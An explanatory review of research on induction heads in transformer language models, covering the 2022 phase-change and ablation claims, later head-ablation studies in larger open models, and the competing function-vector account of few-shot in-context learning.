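# Induction heads after 2022: what follow-up studies confirmed and what they revised

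## Induction heads and the 2022 claims about them

An induction head is a component of transformer language models such as GPT-3. When part of a text begins to repeat, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever came next there. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in December 2021. Less than three months later, they proposed that induction heads may be the mechanism behind most in-context learning (ICL), which is a model's use of information in its prompt without any change to the weights it learned in training.

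In-context learning (ICL) lets a user show a model a few examples of a task and have it carry on without retraining. Induction heads are simple enough for researchers to work out from the weights, at least in small models, so explaining them might also explain ICL. The proposal became a standard reference point in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

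### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they predict the next token. For each position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token there. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which layers communicate. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

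A standard transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, and each head adds its own contribution to the residual stream independently of the others in its layer. A head has two jobs: it chooses where to attend, and it chooses what to write. If $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

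$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left( x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j \right)$$

This version leaves out scaling factors, biases and normalisation. The matrices $W$ hold the head's weights. The query $W_Q x_i$ represents the features to be matched for position $i$, and the key $W_K x_j$ represents the features available for matching at position $j$. The score is high when the query and key match, and the softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head the query-key (QK) circuit. The other half, the output-value (OV) circuit $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes based on the positions it attends to. Because the two circuits use different matrices, researchers can study them separately.

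### The induction circuit in two steps

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) illustrates induction with a text that contains "vintage cars" and later repeats "vintage". We treat each word as one token here. The induction circuit needs two heads in different layers.

The earlier layer contains a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token into the current position. After this step, the vector at the first "cars" encodes both the current token, "cars", and the preceding token, "vintage".

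The induction head itself is in a later layer and acts at the second "vintage". Its query carries the current token, which it compares with keys containing the previous-token head's information about which token preceded each earlier position. The match is at "cars", so most of the attention goes there. The OV circuit then copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "cars". Researchers often abbreviate the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

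Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the later head builds its keys from the earlier head's output. In the simplest case, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $t_i^T W\, t_{j-1}$, where $t$ stands for a token and $W$ is a matrix that gives high values when its two inputs are the same token. The token at $j$ doesn't affect this score and matters only afterwards, when the head copies it.

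The same formula explains why a model with a single attention layer cannot form ordinary induction heads. No earlier head records which token came before $j$, so the score can depend on the tokens at $i$ and $j$ but not on the one before $j$. One-layer models copy more crudely, by attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on the general statistics of language. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads were substantially devoted to copying. Induction does not depend on these statistics, because its rule holds for any tokens A and B.

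Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a two-layer, attention-only model (one without MLPs) a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though no such text occurs in training data. Their weights were consistent with this behaviour, since the heads stood out for positive eigenvalues in both their QK and OV circuits. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a matrix maps some combination of tokens back onto itself, as copying and matching both require. This check was not circular, because the team had picked the heads for their unusually strong composition, which does not by itself imply positive eigenvalues.

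A later correction fixed a software bug that had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. There is also more than one way to build the circuit. In GPT-2, the Anthropic researchers saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

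### Scoring a head

Circuits are much harder to read from weights once a model has MLPs, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by what they do. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Using random tokens excludes heads that only predict plausible continuations.

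The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to the token after the earlier occurrence. Take the six-token sequence K R M K R M. The first three tokens have no earlier occurrence and do not count. For the other three, an invented head might behave like this:

| Position | Current token | Earlier occurrence | Token that followed it | Attention paid to that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
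| 4 | K | position 1 | R, position 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | R | position 2 | M, position 3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | M | position 3 | K, position 4 | 0.7 |

The head's score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over every position up to and including the current one would score (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 3, or about 0.21. This baseline approaches zero as sequences get longer. A perfect previous-token head scores zero because it attends only to the token immediately before the current one.

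Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaged over ten sequences. Crosbie and Shutova repeated 50 tokens four times, averaged over five sequences, and dropped the separate copying test. They state that the score is a proxy and that confirming a true induction head would take a mechanistic check. The "induction heads" that studies of this kind remove from large models are heads with high scores, whose circuits nobody has traced.

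### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers use the term ICL for two quantities that need not move together. Few-shot ICL accuracy is the more familiar: the prompt shows a handful of input-output examples, then a new query, and the researcher counts how often the model answers correctly. The other measure needs no task at all. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better, and it tends to fall as a text goes on and the model has more to work with. The token-loss difference captures that fall:

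$$\text{token-loss difference} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

A higher value means more benefit from context. Olsson and colleagues call the quantity the in-context learning score and define it with the opposite sign. They preferred it to few-shot accuracy because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it cannot isolate any particular behaviour.

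Olsson and colleagues found that, after the early part of training, the token-loss difference was nearly the same, about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the probability the model gives the correct token is, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Larger models predict better throughout the text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. Few-shot ability, by contrast, grows with model size, so a mechanism that explains the token-loss difference may explain little of few-shot accuracy.

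Few-shot tasks also differ in how far copying could help. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the query. For example, the query might be "chair, plum, seven" after examples that show the model should pick out the fruit. In an abstractive task, the answer is absent from the query, as when the examples pair countries with capitals and the query is "Peru". A head that copies tokens has an obvious use in extractive tasks but a less obvious one in abstractive tasks, although the answer may still appear elsewhere in the prompt. This usually happens in classification, where the earlier examples contain the labels.

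### Ways of disabling a head

Researchers use ablation to find out what a head contributes. They disable the head and measure what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a body of text, which removes information specific to the prompt but keeps the head's usual level of output.

The choice of ablation method matters because later layers have adapted to a head's usual output. Olsson and colleagues, who used zero ablation, note that removing a head can shift the input to an MLP enough to stop its neurons working properly, even when the head had no meaningful role in the behaviour under study. Mean ablation, which Crosbie and Shutova used, reduces this risk. Neither method accounts for redundancy. If two heads do the same work, removing one may have almost no effect.

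In their main 2022 ablations, Olsson and colleagues ran each model once and saved the attention patterns of all its heads. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns fixed to the saved ones. Later heads lost the information that the ablated head would have passed on, but still attended to the same positions. This method suits induction heads, which affect the prediction through their output, but it is bound to understate the effect of previous-token heads, whose role in the circuit is to influence where another head attends.

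### The 2022 study

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. These included small attention-only models and small models with MLPs, both with one to six layers, and six full-scale models ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest had altered architectures or served as controls. The team also trained some of the small architectures on a second dataset, made up only of books. They took 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model. They trained each model once.

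In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed roughly level. Olsson and colleagues place this rise at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, but at 1 to 3 billion when describing the small models. In large models it comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this episode the phase change. One-layer models did not go through it.

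Individual predictions changed as induction would suggest. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" earlier in the text.

More than 75% of the final token-loss difference arose during the phase change, but Olsson and colleagues warned against crediting induction heads with all of it. Models may learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, and other mechanisms that form as a result might also contribute to ICL. The coincidence in timing is also weaker evidence when it is based on 15 snapshots rather than 200. Even if the token-loss difference stays level after the phase change, the mechanism behind it may change. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so maintaining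 the same difference from that lower loss may require additional mechanisms.

To go beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture. In what they called a smeared-key model, each head can blend the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that training adjusts for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the head is an ordinary one. At lower values its keys carry information about the preceding token, which a previous-token head would otherwise supply, so a single layer suffices for induction. If induction heads drive the rise in the token-loss difference, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the rise and deeper ones should show it sooner. As predicted, the one-layer model went through a phase change, and the two-layer model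 went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. This is good evidence that access to the preceding token was the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about induction, since smeared keys would help any head that can use that information. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, and that larger models might use other mechanisms too.

The ablations were the most direct test. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablations are fairly easy to interpret in these models because the logits are close to a sum of separate contributions from the heads, plus a term that depends only on the current token and so cannot contribute to ICL. Removing most other heads increased the token-loss difference, likely because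 this worsened ordinary prediction and left more room for context to reduce the loss. The measure can therefore go up when a model gets worse.

Ablations in small models with MLPs supported the same conclusion, but the team considered them only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the primary mechanism. Some results did not fit. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others, and nobody could explain why. The team did not run ablations on the full-scale models because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

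### Translation and abstract patterns

For large models, the paper gave examples instead. Olsson and colleagues chose three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the behavioural definition on random tokens, then examined how they behaved on other text. One copied text literally, and another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation came next, even when the word order differed.

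The third head was tested on an invented classification task. Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and a digit from 0 to 3 marked the combination. To predict the digit for a line such as "January bird", the head tended to attend to the digits of earlier lines of the same type, such as "April fish", even though the lines shared no words. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had attended evenly to all the earlier digits.

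| Head in the 40-layer model | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The copying score runs from −1 to 1, so the translation head's 0.20 is low. The head often attended to the right word without directly raising the logit of its translation, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers complete the translation. They interpreted all three heads as performing "fuzzy" induction, in which a head finds something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. What counts as similar depends on how abstract a representation the earlier layers supply. Literal copying would then be a special case. They also wrote that they could not yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do this in general. The team chose the examples by hand and recorded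 where the heads attended and which logits they raised. No one had removed the heads to see whether translation or classification suffered.

### How strong the evidence was

Olsson and colleagues graded their own case, separating the modest claim that induction heads contribute something to ICL from the claim that they account for most of it:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
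|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some ICL | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most ICL | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In this table, ICL means falling loss over the length of a text. The evidence was causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for large ones. The link between the two was that models of every size above one layer went through the same phase change, with similar amounts of ICL before and after it. It would be odd if the mechanism changed with scale and left no trace in any measurement. The paper's main concern was that larger models have many more heads, so other combinations of heads might form at the same time as induction heads and together matter more.

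Two outside researchers contributed replications. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only models. He also tested the mechanism by replacing each head's attention scores with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head caused. For the induction head, the rule [A][B] … [A] recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained by these rules. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to public models and found candidate heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

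The 2022 account contains five claims that can stand or fall separately, and later studies have tested them with different models and methods:

1. **The circuit exists.** Trained language models contain induction heads, and previous-token heads supply them with the information they match on.
2. **It forms in a phase change.** Induction heads appear together, in a short period early in training, as the token-loss difference rises sharply.
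3. **It drives the token-loss difference.** Most of the benefit that models draw from a longer text comes from induction heads.
4. **It drives few-shot ICL in large models.** Olsson and colleagues did not measure few-shot accuracy, but many readers took the proposal in this sense. The main rival explanation involves function-vector heads, whose output carries a representation of the task shown in the examples.
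5. **The same heads also do "fuzzy" matching.** Heads that copy random tokens also translate and match abstract patterns, and the work does not fall to a separate population such as concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

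## Removing induction heads from larger models

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. Once companies had released large models with open weights, outside researchers could remove heads and count how many answers the models still got right.

### Pruning a 66-billion-parameter model

In the earliest work at this scale, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a large model is needed for few-shot prompting. They used OPT-66B, an open counterpart to GPT-3 with 4,608 attention heads in 64 layers.

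Removing each head in turn and rerunning 14 tasks was too expensive, so they estimated the importance of each head $h$ from gradients:

$$I_h = \text{average over prompts of } \left| A_h^T \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h} \right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the output changes, so multiplying it by the output approximates the effect on the loss of setting the output to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every head on a prompt. The score is an absolute value, so a head that makes answers worse can score as high as one that makes them better.

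The team then removed heads in steps of 10%, least important first. They ranked the heads separately for each task and for prompts with zero, one and five examples. Average accuracy hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads (some 3,200), but it held only until they had removed 10–20% of the MLPs.

To find out whether the important heads were induction heads, Bansal and colleagues scored every head on repeated random tokens and added up the prefix-matching scores. Most of this total remained after the least important 20% of heads were removed, and it fell steeply only after 40% were gone. Important heads therefore tended to have higher prefix-matching scores, especially when the prompts contained examples. The total copying score, by contrast, fell steadily from the start, which means that unimportant heads could copy too.

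Bansal and colleagues took the overlap as support for the 2022 account, while noting that induction heads were not the only heads capable of sophisticated in-context behaviour. This support is weak by later standards. They never removed only the induction heads, so the overlap is a correlation between two scores. Their definition of in-context learning also included zero-shot accuracy, where the prompt has no examples. The importance rankings for zero-shot and few-shot prompts were almost as similar (rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.39) as the rankings for one and five examples (0.41), so the importance scores may largely identify heads that the model needs for these tasks in general.

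### Removing the heads with the highest scores

Crosbie and Shutova ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score, then mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3%, or roughly 10 and 30 heads in Llama. Only about 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more, although the highest score was 0.98. As a control, the researchers ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, in case those layers were more sensitive to damage.

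Their main tasks used invented rules that a model could learn only from the prompt. In the repetition task, a sequence like T K T K is labelled "Foo" and a random sequence like T K R W is labelled "Bar". The recursion task uses sequences like T K K K, and the centre-embedding task uses sequences like T K R K T. In the word tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". For the two-label word tasks, the researchers left out examples that began with the same word as the query, so the model could not find that word and copy its label.

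| Accuracy of Llama-3-8B (%) | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion, 10 examples | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding, 10 examples | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
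| Word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Chance is 50% with two labels and 25% with four. The paper's main reported figure, a fall of up to about 32%, is the 31.6 percentage point drop on repetition after 1% of heads were removed. Removing 3% brought all three letter tasks close to chance. Zero ablation gave almost the same result for repetition (59.5%, compared with 59.7%), so the effect does not depend on the ablation method.

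*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an even more concentrated effect in the related model Llama-3.1-8B. On sequences that contained the target pattern, removing the top-scoring head made little difference, but removing more than three effectively disabled detection. One would expect this if a few heads perform the same function.

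InternLM2-20B was more robust. Removing the top 1% of heads reduced its accuracy on repetition from 88.1% to 73.4%, and removing the top 3% reduced it only slightly further, to 72.5%. Accuracy on all three letter tasks stayed at 60% or above, so the larger model must have had some other way of doing them. Its biggest loss was on word pairs with four labels, where removing the top 3% reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%.

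### Smaller effects on language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven standard classification datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For these they calculated an "ICL benefit", which is accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. This helps show whether removing heads impairs the model's ability to learn from examples or damages the model more generally.

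The effect was clearest on a dataset for classifying whether a sentence expresses an opinion. Ten examples raised the intact Llama's accuracy from 52.6% to 74.7%, but only from 52.7% to 60.7% after the top 1% of heads were removed. Removing those heads reduced the benefit of the examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads, and did not lower zero-shot accuracy.

On sentiment, the benefit of examples fell by 113%, but the change was small in absolute terms. Examples had added only 2.2 points, and ten-shot accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.5%. On hate-speech detection, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama did not reduce the benefit at all.

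The damaged model did much worse on the same sentiment task when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative". With these labels, removing the high-scoring heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 93.0%. The high-scoring heads seem to matter most when a model has to infer what the labels mean from the examples in the prompt, without help from what it learned in training about words like "positive". But the effect depends on the model. InternLM2 lost 0.7 points on the sentiment task with arbitrary labels, but 18.4 points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

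### Blocking only the induction pattern

Ablating a head removes all its functions at once. To isolate the function of interest, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to positions directly after earlier tokens of the same category. At a furniture word, for example, a head could no longer attend to the professions that followed other furniture words. At the final colon, where the model must predict a label, the head could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In the letter tasks, the block covered only labels, colons and line breaks.

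| Accuracy (%), 10 examples | Intact | Top 3% removed | Pattern blocked in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, 2 labels | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, 2 labels | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 |

In Llama, the block caused most of the damage that removing the heads did, and in InternLM2 it caused more damage than removal. A plausible explanation for the InternLM2 result is that a blocked head still has to attend somewhere, so it writes irrelevant information into the residual stream, while a mean-ablated head writes only its average output.

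The attention block is the study's best evidence that the heads contribute through where they attend, but it is weaker evidence that they perform induction. Every label in these prompts follows a colon, so at the final colon the block hides all earlier labels, right and wrong. This would disrupt any head that reads labels, however it chooses among them. The study includes random heads as a control for removal but reports no similar control for the block. It also does not include a test of the block on the language tasks.

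### Serial recall

If induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, removing them should make a model less likely to continue a list in its original order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues tested this in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), using the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle. They measured the probability the model gave to the word that came after the repeated word in the list, and averaged it over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between particular words.

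In five of the eight versions, this word was clearly more probable than the others on the list, but its probability was still small. The highest was 0.071, in the base version of Gemma, compared with 0.002 for each word if all 500 were equally likely. In both versions of Llama, the word's probability was below 0.002, so there was hardly any bias to remove.

Ablation had the expected effect in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral. The probability was 0.043 with one top-scoring head removed and 0.014 with 100 removed, but rose to 0.069 when researchers removed 100 random heads instead. Random removal increased the bias in most models, perhaps because some other heads normally reduce it. The exception was base Gemma, where removing the top 100 heads reduced the probability from 0.071 to 0.002, but removing 100 random heads reduced it to 0.005, so the drop is weak evidence about induction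 heads in particular.

Bajaj and colleagues then gave the models a few-shot version of the task. Each prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and ended with a new list to reproduce. Mistral and Gemma did not learn this reliably. For Llama and Qwen, the table gives the probability that the model, having recalled one letter, continued with the next letter in the list:

| Model | Intact | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | Top 100 removed | Random 100 removed |
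|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

In three of the four models, removing the 50 top-scoring heads clearly does more damage than removing 50 random ones. Removing 100 random heads does so much damage that the comparison loses much of its value. Bajaj and colleagues also used a looser control than Crosbie and Shutova, drawing random heads from outside the 300 with the highest scores without matching the layers.

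Their scores are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. They report an average score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reached 0.3. The two teams used different test sequences, but a gap this large suggests that their scales are not comparable. Reproducing a list is also close to what induction heads do by definition, so the results support a role in literal copying but are much weaker evidence of one in few-shot tasks where the model has to work out a rule.

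### Speech models and latent attention

Induction heads also seem to matter when part of the prompt is speech. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B with further training on mixed text and speech, as it learned from examples to read sentences aloud. They selected the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech tokens and the 50 with the highest on text tokens. The two groups shared 25 heads. Zeroing either group greatly reduced performance, while zeroing random heads had little effect. The 25 heads only in the speech group mattered more than the 25 only in the text group. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, connected a speech encoder to unmodified language models by training only a small network between them. They stopped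 ten heads, chosen for their scores on random text, from attending to the speech. With a Llama model, the word error rate rose from 3.3–3.6% to 7.1–8.3% across three training runs. With a Gemma model, it rose from about 4% to between 23% and 54%. Blocking random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing.

The position of induction heads may depend on the type of attention. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced to save memory, all heads in a layer build their keys and values from one shared, compressed vector. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind and found five induction heads among its 192 heads, all in layer 12 of 24. They suggest that the shared vector pushes the heads into one layer, but they did not train a matching model with ordinary attention for comparison. The five heads' scores were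 only 0.19 to 0.25, and the researchers did not remove them to test their effect.

### What a score selects

Ablation can show that a trained model does worse on a task without certain heads, but the size of the drop does not measure how much of the task those heads perform. For example, removing a head that supplies an essential input can cause complete failure even if other components perform most of the computation. Olsson and colleagues had already observed that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their separate contributions. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their method cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

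The way researchers choose heads creates another difficulty. They measure a head's attention on repeated random tokens, then remove its entire output on a different kind of prompt, including any effects unrelated to repetition. A ranking by prefix matching alone would place the translation head that Olsson and colleagues described near the top, although it did little direct copying. Researchers who ablated it would then count the loss of translation as evidence for induction.

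Comparisons with randomly chosen heads do not establish that heads with high induction scores matter because they perform induction. Many heads in a large model contribute little to any given task, so the comparison shows only that high-scoring heads matter more than typical ones, possibly for a different reason. This is a practical concern because Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that function-vector heads also tend to have relatively high induction scores.

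One remedy is to rank heads by both induction score and function-vector score, then set aside the strongest function-vector heads before choosing which induction heads to remove. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) sets aside the top 2% of function-vector heads and reports that removing the remaining induction heads still lowers few-shot performance. This makes the two groups easier to compare, but it cannot separate two functions within the same head.

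## Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

To answer a few-shot prompt, a model needs some representation of the task the examples show. If the examples pair countries with capitals, something at the final position must lead the model to name the new country's capital and not its currency. In 2023, two teams extracted such a representation from one prompt and used it to make the model perform the task in another prompt with no useful examples. Their results offered an explanation of few-shot ICL that does not depend on copying. Later studies compared this explanation with induction by removing function-vector heads and induction heads from the same models.

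### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the residual-stream vector at the final arrow after an intermediate layer, which they called a task vector. They then gave the model the real query without examples and replaced the vector at the arrow, after the same layer, with the task vector. Using a dummy query kept information about the real query out of the task vector.

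Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy. With neither examples nor a task vector, the models reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and the task vector from another. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from the task of picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the vector, although they could still attend to the examples.

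A vector saved in this way holds everything the model has computed at that position, so it does not reveal which components supplied the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to individual attention heads. They tested each head in three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, each with ten examples, and average the head's output at the last position.
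2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that no rule connects inputs with answers, and record the probability that the model gives to the right answer for the query.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but substitute the average from step 1 for the head's output, and see how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

The average gain over prompts and tasks is the head's function-vector (FV) score:

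$$\text{FV score}(a) = \text{average over } t \text{ and } \tilde p \text{ of } \left[ P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p) \right]$$

Here $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on correct prompts for task $t$, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt for the same task, and $y$ is the right answer. The following numbers are invented and show two heads on one shuffled prompt from each of three tasks:

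| Task and right answer | Probability on the shuffled prompt | With head A's average output | With head B's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: "Nairobi" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Antonyms: "cold" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Plurals: "boxes" | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Head A's score is (0.08 + 0.05 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.05, and head B's is zero. Real scores are rarely higher than head A's. The highest was about 0.053 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

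Since no single head restores much, Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads (10 of 448 in GPT-J) and called the sum a function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals.

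| Accuracy (%) | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + function vector | No examples | No examples + function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaced the examples. It came close with shuffled examples, but with no examples it restored little more than half of the accuracy in the two smaller models. Even without the vector, the models did much better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer expected. For the same reason, the FV score can miss heads that mainly convey the format or the range of possible answers.

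The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words *The word "x", means*, GPT-J produced the antonym of x in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it.

A function vector is the same for every query in a task, so it cannot contain the answer. Its effect falls sharply when researchers add it in late layers, which suggests that the layers between the insertion point and the output use it to compute the answer. It is also more than a fixed offset between words, as Todd and colleagues argue using antonyms. If adding a vector to "hot" gave "cold" and adding the same vector to "cold" gave "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so the vector would have to be zero.

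It is less clear how the model builds such a vector from the examples. Hendel and colleagues did not explain this, and they studied only simple tasks with one-token answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the process as poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

### FV heads that resemble induction heads

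On few-shot prompts, the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would do the same, because the prompt ends with "A:" and the answers are the tokens that followed each earlier "A:".

To find out whether the ten heads were induction heads, Todd and colleagues measured their prefix matching on repeated random tokens. Three had high scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). Several of the others attended to the answers in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens. Some heads with high prefix-matching scores had little effect on the tasks. The team concluded that induction heads and heads of some other type both help form function vectors.

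Three induction heads ranked highly even though the team computed the scores on 18 abstractive tasks, which offer little scope for copying. The other heads are harder to classify. They might read answers in a way unrelated to induction, or they might match on something more abstract than identical tokens, which a test on random tokens would not detect.

### Both scores in twelve models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They measured induction scores on 1,000 sequences, each made up of 50 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. For the ablations, they computed FV scores on 26 of their 45 few-shot tasks and tested accuracy on the other 19, so they did not choose heads using the test tasks.

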